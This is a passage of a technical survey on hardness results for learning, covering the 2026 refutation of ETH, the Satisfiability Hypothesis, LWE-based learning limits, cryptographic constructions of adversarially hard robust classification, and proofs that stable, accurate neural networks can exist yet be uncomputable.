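Up to a constant factor, the exponent divided by $n$ is $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$, so the running time is subexponential. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is $n$ at $n=2^{16}$, $n/2$ at $n=2^{256}$ and $n/16$ at $n=2^{65{,}536}$. The running time is also far from polynomial. At $n=2^{256}$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs $2^{768}$ of them, while the new bound is 2 to the power $2^{255}$.

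Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* why the gain is so slow. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of $K$ nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and it must sum over all possible strings. It works in levels, each of which squares the number of nodes but divides the exponent by only $\sqrt2$. After $j$ levels there are about $2^{2^j}$ nodes, and the exponent has fallen by a factor of $2^{j/2}$, which is the square root of $\log K$.

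Counting only the main term of the running time, Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class that contains Anthropic's can beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT inputs with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's own algorithm, even after several improvements, breaks even at $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. The $2^{6000}$ limit does not apply to OpenAI's algorithm, which is outside the class, but its break-even point is larger still. Szeider calculated that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses.

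The refutation is secure. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Mazor and Pass. But the refutation has little practical effect. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical 3-SAT solvers. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

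### An older hypothesis that still stands

In 1990, nine years before ETH, Stearns and Hunt made a more cautious conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It concerns formulas of length $L$ whose conditions can have any number of alternatives. Under SH, no algorithm can solve these in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. An algorithm with exponent $L^{0.99}$ would refute SH, but one with exponent $L/\log L$ would not. The new algorithms shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of $L$, so SH still stands.

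Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many lower bounds still hold if SH is true. They prove that SH is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT, that no algorithm solves formulas with $n$ variables in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$. They then track how much each reduction enlarges the problem. For example, a known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into a map with about $s^2$ points, which has a round trip through every point exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that found such trips on maps with $N$ points in time $2^{N^{0.49}}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in about $2^{s^{0.98}}$ steps, which would contradict SH. SH rules out every exponent of the form $N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, which is almost as much as ETH, which ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$.

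More is lost for bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor. In the $k\times k$ clique problem, the points of a network form a square grid, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes $2^{O(k\log k)}$ steps. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than $k\log k$, but under SH an algorithm that takes $2^{O(k)}$ steps remains possible. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$* (Molter, 2026) recovers several bounds of this precision from a different assumption, about finding small groups of mutually linked points in a large network. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails.

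### Two learning results compared

In July 2026, three months before ETH was refuted, Cavalar and colleagues published a hardness result for learning *monotone* formulas, which use AND and OR but never NOT. A lender's rule is monotone if an extra favourable fact can never turn an approval into a refusal. Assuming the randomised version of ETH, they proved that learning monotone formulas of size $n$ on $n$ inputs takes time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial. The learner may return a much larger circuit, but the circuit must be monotone, so the result does not cover every form of improper learning.

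The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula with $v$ variables and builds a source of labelled examples with $n$ inputs, where $\log n$ is roughly $\sqrt v$. If the 3-SAT formula has a solution, a small monotone formula labels every example correctly. If it has none, even fairly large monotone circuits label little more than half of the examples correctly. Running a learner and testing its accuracy therefore shows whether a solution exists. Under ETH, finding this out takes at least $2^{cv}$ steps, which is $n^{c\log n}$ because $v$ is about $(\log n)^2$.

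Neither paper states what this bound becomes under SH, but Brunner and colleagues' method applies to a slightly weaker, deterministic version of the reduction. With the randomised version of SH in place of ETH, $2^{cv}$ becomes $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$, and the bound becomes $n^{(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon'}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon'>0$. This still grows faster than any polynomial, so the main conclusion holds.

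Cavalar and colleagues also prove a bound of $n^{\Omega(\log\log n)}$ for much smaller formulas. This bound may still be true, but its proof does not work under SH. The proof uses a reduction that takes $2^{O(v/\log v)}$ steps, and SH allows a 3-SAT algorithm that is just as fast, so a learner that beat the bound would not contradict SH.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses a cryptographic assumption instead and covers every form of improper learning. A *junta* is a rule that depends on only a few of its inputs. If a disease depends on ten of 20,000 genes, for example, a learner that tries every set of ten has about $3\times10^{36}$ sets to check. It had been an open question for years whether a fundamentally faster method exists.

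LWE hides a list of $n$ secret numbers. Each sample consists of $n$ random numbers and their weighted sum, with the secret numbers as weights. A small random error is added to the sum, and only the remainder after division by a fixed number is kept. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find the secret. The assumption is that no fast program can tell these samples from purely random numbers. Vardi uses two versions of it:

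- The weaker version rules out programs that run in time $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ for one fixed $\beta$ between one half and 1, such as 0.51. It implies that no polynomial-time method learns juntas on $N$ inputs that depend on $\log N$ of them, or decision trees with up to $N$ leaves.
- The stronger version rules out every time of the form $2^{o(n)}$. It implies that learning these rules takes nearly as long as the best known method, whose running time is $N^{O(\log N)}$.

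The stronger version is the same kind of claim as ETH and could be refuted in the same way. An LWE algorithm with as large a speedup as the new 3-SAT algorithms would refute the stronger version but not the weaker one, which would still rule out learning juntas and decision trees in polynomial time.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

LWE is a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results found by an internal model. The Record, in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose patterns allow shorter keys and faster encryption. It runs in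 quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial and far less than $2^{n^{0.51}}$. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment* (2026) that the attack does not break the current US post-quantum standards, but expects the attack to improve.

Vardi's result uses plain LWE, in which the random numbers have no structure, and assumes only that this problem is hard for ordinary computers, so the attack does not directly threaten it. However, people believe plain LWE is hard partly because a theorem derives its hardness from the hardness of general lattice problems for quantum computers. If the attack were extended from structured lattices to general ones, the theorem would no longer support Vardi's assumption, although the assumption could still be true. Joshi, Magen and colleagues' result on learning from two sources of worked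 solutions is more exposed, because it directly assumes that general lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but they said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Without more detail, it is too early to tell which hardness results for learning, if any, are at risk. The most likely candidates are older proofs that depend on one particular cipher or number theory problem, such as Kearns and Valiant's 1994 proofs, which derived limits on learning from the difficulty of breaking RSA and of factoring large numbers.

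The general argument from ciphers is much safer because it needs only one secure one-way function. Breaking one cipher leaves all the others as candidates. Neither finding affects the SQ bounds, the NP-hardness of fitting, or SH.

### What a limit is worth if its assumption may fall

Experts have found it hard to predict which assumptions will last. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow named a strong form of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate solutions, as assumptions that nobody could be sure of but that nobody was likely to disprove soon. Ten years later, both questions were settled within three weeks. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The refutation of ETH then refuted the strong form too. The main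 evidence for a hardness assumption is that many people have tried and failed to refute it, and this evidence is weaker now that AI systems can try approaches that people missed.

Even so, refuting an assumption does not make the hard problem easy. It removes one reason to believe in the limit, which may still hold. Making a network more reliable would require a training method that works at realistic sizes, and the refutation of ETH does not provide one.

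The limits that deserve the most confidence rest on a weak assumption and leave a wide margin for error. The best example is the argument from cryptography, which shows that an efficient method for learning everything a modest network can represent would make secure encryption impossible. A bound that depends on the exact exponent of one problem deserves much less trust. Neither kind of result gives a failure rate for any particular network.

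## Proofs that robust behaviour can be harder to learn than average accuracy

The hardness proofs covered so far involve tasks on which every efficient learner does badly even on average, and nobody would deploy a network trained on one of them. Deployed networks are accurate on average, and the concern is the inputs on which they still fail. Theorists have therefore looked for tasks that are easy to learn with good average accuracy but hard to learn robustly, and they have found several, nearly all artificial.

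### An easy clue that a small change can erase

The *robust error* of a predictor $h$ is the probability that some change $z$, of size at most $r$, makes its answer differ from the correct label $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,h(x+z)\neq y\ \text{ for some } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le r\,\big].$$

With $r=0$ this is the ordinary error.

Bubeck and colleagues showed that if a robust predictor exists, finding one does not take much data. Suppose one of $N$ candidate predictors has zero robust error. A learner with unlimited time can try every small change to every training example and discard each candidate that fails on any of them. A candidate with robust error above $\varepsilon$ passes this test on $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the formula for the lender's rule applies again. With $2^{1000}$ candidates, about 70,000 examples are enough for a robust error of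 at most 1% with 99% confidence, but the learner may have to check all $2^{1000}$ candidates.

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task for which no efficient statistical query (SQ) learner can avoid such a search. The task hides a pattern in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. A small example has one hidden direction. In class A, the coordinate along that direction is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. In class B, it is $0$ with probability $2/3$, and $-\sqrt3$ or $\sqrt3$ with probability $1/6$ each. In both classes, this coordinate has mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard normal variable. In every other direction, both classes follow a standard normal distribution.

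Anyone who knows the direction can tell the classes apart, because the possible values along it in one class are at least 0.73 from those in the other. Any change to the input smaller than 0.36 therefore leaves the answer the same. But the two classes have the same means, variances and average cubes, so a learner that does not know the direction and measures only these cannot tell them apart.

Fourth powers distinguish the classes in this small example, since they average 1 in class A and 3 in class B. But with 10 possible values in one class and 11 in the other, all the averages agree up to the 19th power. In 1,000 dimensions there are about $5\times10^{41}$ different products of 20 coordinates, far too many to measure. The full construction also blurs the values slightly and uses many hidden directions to increase the distance between the classes. By Pythagoras' theorem, classes that are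 0.73 apart in each of 100 directions are 7.3 apart overall.

At this stage the task is hard for an SQ learner even on average. Bubeck and colleagues made it easy by adding one more coordinate, which is 0 in class A and a small number $\rho$ in class B. A linear separator that uses only this coordinate is always right, and standard methods find it quickly. But a change of size $\rho$ can turn one value into the other, and the class can then be identified only from the hidden pattern. They proved that an SQ learner that is robust to changes larger than $\rho$ needs exponentially many averages, even if it receives each one with exponential precision.

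The proof does not rule out an efficient learner that examines individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does on parity. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that such a learner exists, because the only such exceptions known in 2018 involved linear equations like those for parity, but they have no proof. The proof also concerns a robust classifier that tolerates only small changes. Ignoring constant factors, it withstands changes of size at most 4 when inputs have a million coordinates and a typical length of 1,000.

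### Tasks built from ciphers and codes

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues aimed to close both gaps in a sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). A pseudorandom generator, such as Goldreich's, stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to any efficient program. Suppose class A consists of strings of 200 coin flips and class B of 200-bit strings generated from 100-bit seeds. Only $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings belong to class B, and at most about one random string in 700 lies within 20 bit flips of any of them. A classifier that assigns a string to class B if it is within ten bit flips of a generated one is therefore robust to ten bit flips on nearly every input. But no efficient program can compute this classifier, because such a program would break the generator.

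The sequel therefore uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a *trapdoor*, a secret that allows its holder to recognise the generated strings. The generator works with remainders after division by $N$, the product of two large secret primes. It starts from a random square, repeatedly takes square roots, and outputs a bit recording whether each root is even or odd. The string includes the starting point, so anyone who knows the primes can take the same roots and check the bits. For everyone else, recognising the strings is hard if it is hard to tell which numbers are squares in this arithmetic. A fast method for factoring large numbers would refute that assumption. As before, an extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes the task easy on average.

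Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this result. The primes help to recognise an intact string, but the only known way to use them to repair a damaged one is to try undoing every possible set of flips. For a 1,000-bit string, that takes about 500,000 attempts for up to two flips and more than $10^{23}$ for up to ten. The known efficient classifier therefore handles only a small, fixed number of flips.

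An *error-correcting code* solves this problem by storing a message with enough redundancy that a reader can repair it. A simple code repeats every bit five times and the reader takes the majority value, so two flips can never change the result. Degwekar and colleagues combined a better code with the kind of cipher described earlier. Each input contains an encoded message, which consists of a random string and one extra bit. In class A the extra bit is the one that the cipher computes from the random string, and in class B it is the opposite. The label also appears at the front of the input, without the code's protection.

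A learner can solve the task by reading the label, unless an attacker may flip it. In that case the learner has to predict the cipher, which no efficient learner can do. Someone with the key can still repair the message and check the bit, even after an attacker has changed an eighth of the string. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, so it is about as credible as the general argument from ciphers.

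The same approach works with any class of rules that is hard to learn. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proved this with the majority-vote code, by repeating each input bit and adding the label at the end. The new task is easy on average because the learner can read the added label, but an attacker can remove that label, so learning the task robustly is as hard as learning the original rules.

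One of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks is more natural because it needs no added label. Class A consists of the strings of a *linear code*, in which adding any two strings bit by bit (with $1+1=0$) gives another string of the code. Class B consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. With enough examples, a learner can use Gaussian elimination to recover the whole code, then recognise both classes and produce new members. But flipping a single bit takes a string out of both classes. Classifying damaged strings amounts to solving noisy linear equations, which is also what makes parity hard to learn from noisy labels. In a string of 10,000 bits, a classifier with unlimited computation could tolerate about 1,000 flips, and an efficient classifier built with secret information about the code could tolerate about 10. If noisy parity is hard to learn, an efficient learner can't find either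 classifier.

### Would a natural task yield a cipher?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient learner can find one, because a fast attacking program can alter the inputs so that every learned classifier does little better than guessing. If this program alters many inputs from each class, the two sets of altered inputs must be very different, since the robust classifier can still tell them apart, but no efficient learner can learn to do so. If an efficient program can also generate the data, an earlier theorem shows how to build a one-way function, and hence a cipher, from the two sources of altered inputs.

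They call this a "win-win" result because either efficient robust learning is possible or the task provides new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if a task such as classifying images gave rise to ciphers. They tentatively conclude that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient method can learn it, but researchers have not yet found it.

This is some reason for optimism, but not a proof. Degwekar and colleagues point out that their definition of hardness is demanding, since one attacking program has to defeat every classifier that an efficient learner could produce. Many attacks on real networks instead search for the weaknesses of one network. If every network trained on a natural task were fragile in its own way, the task might not meet the definition, in which case the theorem would not apply.

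### Hardness can also stop the attacker

Attackers have limited computing power too. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used this limit to protect a classifier with *digital signatures*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a reasonable time.

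In their construction, each input comes with a signature and the public key for checking it, and an error-correcting code protects the key. The system checks the signature first. If it is valid, an ordinary fragile classifier labels the input; otherwise, the system reports tampering. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a signature, which takes too long, or substitute a different public key, which changes more bits than the attacker is allowed to. Efficient attackers therefore succeed hardly more often than the fragile classifier errs on unaltered inputs. An attacker with unlimited time could find a valid signature by trial and error, and would succeed at least as often as against the fragile classifier alone.

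A classifier that reports tampering may not help a car that has to decide at once what a road sign means. Garg and colleagues therefore designed another task in which the classifier always gives an answer. Each input contains many copies of a signature, which is valid in one class and invalid in the other. The classifier checks whether at least one copy is valid. An efficient attacker cannot forge a valid copy, and the limit on changes to the input prevents the attacker from spoiling all the valid ones. An attacker with unlimited time can forge one and so make the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

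This protection also depends on computational hardness. Garg and colleagues proved that if attackers with unlimited computing power do noticeably better than efficient ones on data that an efficient program can generate, then some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, not only in the worst case. Such protection therefore could not exist in Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on typical inputs.

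The signature scheme also requires someone to sign each input before an attacker can alter it. A camera could sign its image files, but that would not help if an attacker had put a sticker on a road sign before the photo was taken. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness can protect classifiers on natural tasks such as recognising images.

### When the data do not settle the answer

Some obstacles to robust learning depend on which answer counts as correct for a changed input, not on computing power. The formula for robust error above requires the predictor to keep giving the original input's label. Gourdeau and colleagues instead require it to agree with the true rule on every changed input, even where the true answer changes. For parity, flipping one of the hidden bits changes the correct answer, so a perfect predictor has a robust error of 100% by the formula above and 0% by Gourdeau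 and colleagues' definition.

Under their definition, they proved that no non-trivial class of rules can be learned robustly from a feasible number of examples if the inputs can come from any source and an attacker may flip a single bit. Suppose a lender approves either everyone with a job or everyone with a bank account, and every applicant in the data has both or neither. Both rules fit the data and would predict new applicants from the same source without error. But if an attacker removes an applicant's bank account, the two rules disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. The robust error is therefore at least one half for at least one of the two rules, however much computing the learner does.

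This is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' finding that a modest number of examples is enough, because their definition treats an example's own label as the right answer for every input near it. Under Gourdeau and colleagues' definition, the learner would also need labels for the changed inputs, which the data may not contain.

Assumptions about the source of inputs can make robust learning possible again. A source is *log-Lipschitz* if changing one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a fixed factor, such as three. Such a source must sometimes produce applicants with a job but no bank account. For these sources, Gourdeau and colleagues showed how to robustly learn any conjunction that requires certain facts and forbids none, if the attacker can change at most about $\log n$ of the $n$ bits. If the attacker can change many more, no feasible number of examples is enough,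 even when all inputs are equally likely.

Suppose each fact about an applicant is equally likely to be true or false. If the rule requires 10 facts to be true, about one applicant in 1,000 qualifies, and 100,000 examples contain about 100 approvals, enough to work out the rule exactly. If it requires 40, a million examples will almost certainly contain no approvals, so the learner can't tell which facts matter. This is harmless if an attacker can change only five facts. Fewer than one applicant in a million is that close to qualifying, so a predictor that rejects everyone is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change 20 facts can make more than half of all applicants qualify. A learner that can choose which applicants to ask about avoids the problem. It starts with an applicant for whom every fact is true, then makes one fact false at a time to see which changes lead to a rejection.

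### Accuracy on every possible input

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) studied a still stricter requirement in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. *Uniform accuracy* means an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible input, including those far from typical ones. The functions to be learned are ReLU networks with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L$ layers and weights no larger than $c$. The learner may choose each sample point based on earlier answers and has unlimited computing time.

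The difficulty comes from functions that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. With one input, a ReLU network can produce a spike of half-width $w$ and slope $S$ at any point $a$:

$$S\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a+w)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-w)\big].$$

A spike with slope $S$ and half-width $w$ has height $Sw$. If we divide the input space into cells of width $2w$ and there are more cells than samples, some cell contains no sample. A function that is zero except for a spike in that cell gives the same data as a function that is zero everywhere. A spike of height 0.01 and slope 100 has a half-width of 0.0001, which gives 5,000 cells along each axis. With five inputs there are about $3\times10^{18}$ cells.

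Extra layers make this worse, since each one can multiply the slope. For networks up to $3d$ units wide and an error of at most $1/1024$, Berner and colleagues proved that the learner needs at least

$$m\ \ge\ 2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. With $d=15$, $c=2$ and $L=7$ this is about $10^{160}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although such a network has only about 11,000 weights. For a small average squared error, the number of samples need grow only polynomially with $d$, because a narrow spike adds almost nothing to the average. The bound is a limit of data and not of computation, so it needs no unproved assumption and no faster algorithm can remove it.

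Something similar happens in simple experiments. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with one input. The network's average error was about 0.003, but its largest error was 0.19.

By the theorem, every learning method fails on at least one target network, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether each method fails on most. Knowing more about the target can remove the problem. For example, if the target is known to be a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$, then $m$ samples determine it. Uniform accuracy covers inputs that a system may never receive, so a system that lacks it will not necessarily fail in use.

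### Does any natural task behave this way?

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, describe the cryptographic tasks above as "artificial" because they do not correspond to natural classes of rules. The added label is perhaps the less artificial part of these tasks, since real data often contain clues that predict the label but are easy to change, such as the background of a photograph. There is no evidence that the more robust clues are as hard to find as the key to a cipher. People still recognise objects in slightly altered photographs, so robust clues exist, although this doesn't prove that an efficient method can learn them from labelled photographs alone.

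The closest thing to a natural example involves quadratic rules, which add up terms such as $3x_1$ and $-2x_1x_2$ and output "yes" if the total is at least zero. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) considered data that some quadratic rule labels correctly even after a small change to every input number. An efficient learner can find a quadratic rule that fits the unchanged data, but finding one as robust as the best is NP-hard.

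The loss of robustness can be fairly small. With $n$ inputs, Awasthi and colleagues' efficient algorithm finds a quadratic rule that withstands changes smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$. For linear rules, an efficient algorithm achieves full robustness. The hardness result also covers only learners that return a quadratic rule, so a different kind of predictor might avoid the difficulty, as one does for the three-term rules described earlier.

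Robust learning of linear rules becomes harder when some labels are wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case. They also proved that no algorithm that returns a linear rule can be much faster when the attacker may change every input number slightly. But their proof assumes a stronger form of the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer supports this bound.

For some well-behaved data, robustness is hardly any harder to learn than accuracy alone. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, also studied learning linear rules from data with wrong labels, but with inputs from a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal distribution. The standard method fits a polynomial, which may be accurate but change its answer within a tiny distance of many inputs. Lange and Vasilyan restrict the polynomial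 so that small random changes to an input seldom change its answer. They then check random points around each input and reverse the answer where too many of them disagree. The final classifier is robust and nearly as accurate as the best linear rule, and it takes about as long to learn as one produced by the standard method.

Nobody has yet proved that a natural task is easy to learn on average but too hard for any efficient learner to learn robustly. Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question for their thesis that computational limits cause adversarial examples. The question is difficult even to state precisely, because researchers have no agreed mathematical description of natural images.

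## Proofs that a good network exists but no algorithm can find it

A learner with unlimited time could break the ciphers described earlier by trying every key. For some other tasks, a network that does the task provably exists, but no algorithm can find it, however long it runs. The proofs don't rely on any unproved assumption, but they do depend on how an algorithm reads its data.

### Reading real numbers through approximations

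Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly. Even 1/3 has an endless binary expansion, and the matrix that describes an MRI scan can contain irrational numbers. Theorists therefore assume that, for any whole number $n$, an algorithm can obtain a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of each input number. The algorithm must give a good answer for every permitted input, whichever valid approximations it receives.

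No real instrument offers unlimited accuracy, but even with it, some simple questions have no algorithm. Suppose an algorithm must decide whether a number $\delta$ is zero, and every approximation it receives is 0. If it stops after an approximation accurate to $2^{-1000}$, $\delta$ could be 0 or $2^{-1001}$, and either answer is wrong for one of these values. If it waits for a nonzero approximation and $\delta$ is zero, it never stops.

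### A solution that jumps

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, give a small optimisation problem in which this matters:

$$\text{minimise } x_1+x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+(1-\delta)x_2=1,\qquad x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

Suppose a factory buys $x_1$ litres of a chemical from one supplier and $x_2$ litres from another at the same price, and the second supplier's product is $1-\delta$ times as strong as the first's. If $\delta$ is slightly above zero, buying everything from the first supplier is cheapest, so the solution is $(1,0)$. If $\delta$ is slightly below zero, the solution is very close to $(0,1)$, about 1.41 away from $(1,0)$. If $\delta$ is exactly zero, every split costs the same.

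An algorithm that keeps reading 0 must eventually stop and return a plan, and when it stops, $\delta$ could still be slightly positive or negative. Every plan is at least about 0.7 from one of the two solutions, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. A randomised algorithm can choose the supplier by tossing a coin and be right half the time. It cannot do better for both signs of $\delta$, because its probabilities of choosing each supplier add up to at most 1.

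Bastounis and colleagues tested three solvers on the problem in MATLAB, a standard package for numerical work. At $\delta=2^{-24}$ all three were almost exactly right. At $\delta=2^{-26}$ two of them were wrong by 1.4, but all three reported success. These errors were avoidable, since MATLAB's numbers are accurate to about $2^{-52}$ and can represent such a $\delta$. The theorem instead concerns algorithms that can always read more digits but cannot determine how many will be enough.

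### What Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved

A fast MRI scan takes fewer measurements than the image has unknowns, so many images fit the data. A common remedy is to choose the image $x$ that minimises a formula such as

$$\lambda\|x\|_1+\|Ax-y\|_2,$$

where $y$ is the list of $m$ measurements and the matrix $A$ describes how the scanner produces them from the $N$ unknowns in $x$. The first term is small when most entries of $x$ are zero, and the second when the image fits the measurements. A network could be trained to go straight from $y$ to the minimiser.

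Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) first proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that a suitable network always exists. This is unsurprising, because each problem they consider has a finite list of measurements and a large enough network can reproduce any finite list of answers. The training data consist of approximations to $A$ and each $y$, accurate to $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and near-exact solutions of the approximated problems.

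Call an answer correct to $K$ digits if its error is at most $10^{-K}$. For this formula and two similar ones, for every $K\ge3$, every $L\ge1$ and all sizes $m<N$, there is an infinite family of problems for which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm can turn the training data into a network correct to $K$ digits for every problem in the family. No randomised algorithm can do so with probability above 1/2.
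- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but there is no upper limit on the amount of training data that it needs.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits with only $L$ items of training data.

More training data here means finer approximations of the same measurements, not scans of more patients.

The purchase example shows how all three statements can be true at once. Suppose the factory needs $s$ litres instead of one, so the two solutions are $1.41s$ apart. Take $K=3$ and a family with two kinds of order. Small orders have $s=0.002$, and $\delta$ may be zero. Large orders have $s=0.02$, and $\delta$ may be tiny but is never zero.

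No algorithm can guarantee three digits of accuracy, because the smallest error it can guarantee on small orders is 0.0014, which is above 0.001. For two digits, splitting the order equally is accurate enough on small orders, but on large ones it gives an error of 0.014, which is above 0.01. On large orders the algorithm therefore has to read $\delta$ until its sign is clear. This always happens eventually, but there is no limit on how many digits of $\delta$ it must read. For one digit, the error only has to be below 0.1, so the algorithm can split every order equally without reading $\delta$.

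The solutions in the training data do not help, since they solve the approximated problems, which may be on the other side of the jump from the exact ones. *Condition numbers*, which engineers use to spot problems that are sensitive to small errors, do not reveal the difficulty either, because the relevant ones are at most 1 in these families.

Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples, each with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. On a family of problems for which errors of 0.1 or less are impossible to guarantee, the networks had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26. Raising the accuracy of the data from 10 to 30 bits made almost no difference. This agrees with the theorem, but the problems came from families designed to be hard, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary scans.

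### Why more computing power does not help

The algorithm in the purchase example lacks information, unlike a codebreaker, who lacks only time. After any finite number of readings, two problems with very different solutions may still be possible, and no amount of calculation can tell them apart. Colbrook and colleagues' theorem therefore holds even for an imaginary machine that can decide whether any given program will ever stop, which no real computer can do. The theorem would also hold if P = NP.

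The barrier disappears if the user accepts fewer digits, or if the permitted inputs stay away from the jump. For example, if $\delta$ is always at least one millionth away from zero, a reading accurate to $2^{-20}$ is enough to determine its sign.

It can also be impossible to tell when an algorithm has failed. Checking a purchase plan requires knowing the sign of $\delta$, which the algorithm could not determine. Bastounis and colleagues proved that for some families, no algorithm can decide whether a solver got $K$ digits right, even with access to a nearly exact solution.

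### When an algorithm can find a stable and accurate network

Some scans do not contain enough information for any method to be both stable and accurate. Suppose two brain images differ by 10 units because only one contains a tumour, but their measurements differ by less than 0.1. If a method recovers both images to within 0.1, noise of less than 0.1 can change its output by at least 9.8. A guarantee of both stability and accuracy can therefore hold only for a set of images that contains no such pair.

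Colbrook and colleagues do this with two conditions. The image must be nearly *sparse*, which means that when it is written as a sum of small patterns of different sizes, called wavelets, only a limited number of patterns at each size matter. The matrix $A$ must also have the *robust null space property*, which ensures that for any two sparse images $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|x-x'\|_2\le C\,\|A(x-x')\|_2$$

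for some constant $C$. Images that differ a lot then always have clearly different measurements.

Under these conditions, an algorithm can construct a *fast iterative restarted network* (FIRENET). Its layers carry out the steps of an optimisation method that restarts at intervals. The algorithm calculates the weights from $A$ and a few known limits, such as the size of the noise, and needs no example images. If the noise and the image's departure from sparsity total at most $\eta$, the error is at most a constant times

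$$\eta+e^{-n},$$

where the number of layers is proportional to $n$. Doubling $n$ from 7 to 14 reduces the second term from about 0.001 to about 0.000001.

The null space property removes the kind of jump seen in the purchase example. There, buying from the wrong supplier when $\delta$ is one billionth costs only about one billionth more, so a plan can be nearly optimal in cost and still be far from the best plan. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, explains that under this property an image that nearly minimises the formula must be close to the true image, apart from an error due to noise and imperfect sparsity. Algorithms can find an image that nearly minimises the formula.

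In an MRI scan, $A$ meets the condition with high probability if the scanner measures frequencies chosen at random according to a suitable plan, and the number of measurements is proportional to the number of important wavelets times a logarithmic factor.

In tests, tiny changes to the measurements completely deformed the images produced by AUTOMAP, a trained MRI network. Colbrook and colleagues then searched for changes at least as large that would disrupt a FIRENET, but the resulting errors were at most about the size of the changes. They also added a small line of text to an image. Training another network on noisy data made it stable, but it almost erased the text. The same kind of network trained without noise kept the text but was unstable. The FIRENET was stable and kept the text. Its guarantee depends on sparsity, so it does not cover an abnormality that takes many wavelets to describe.

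### Classifiers of a fixed size

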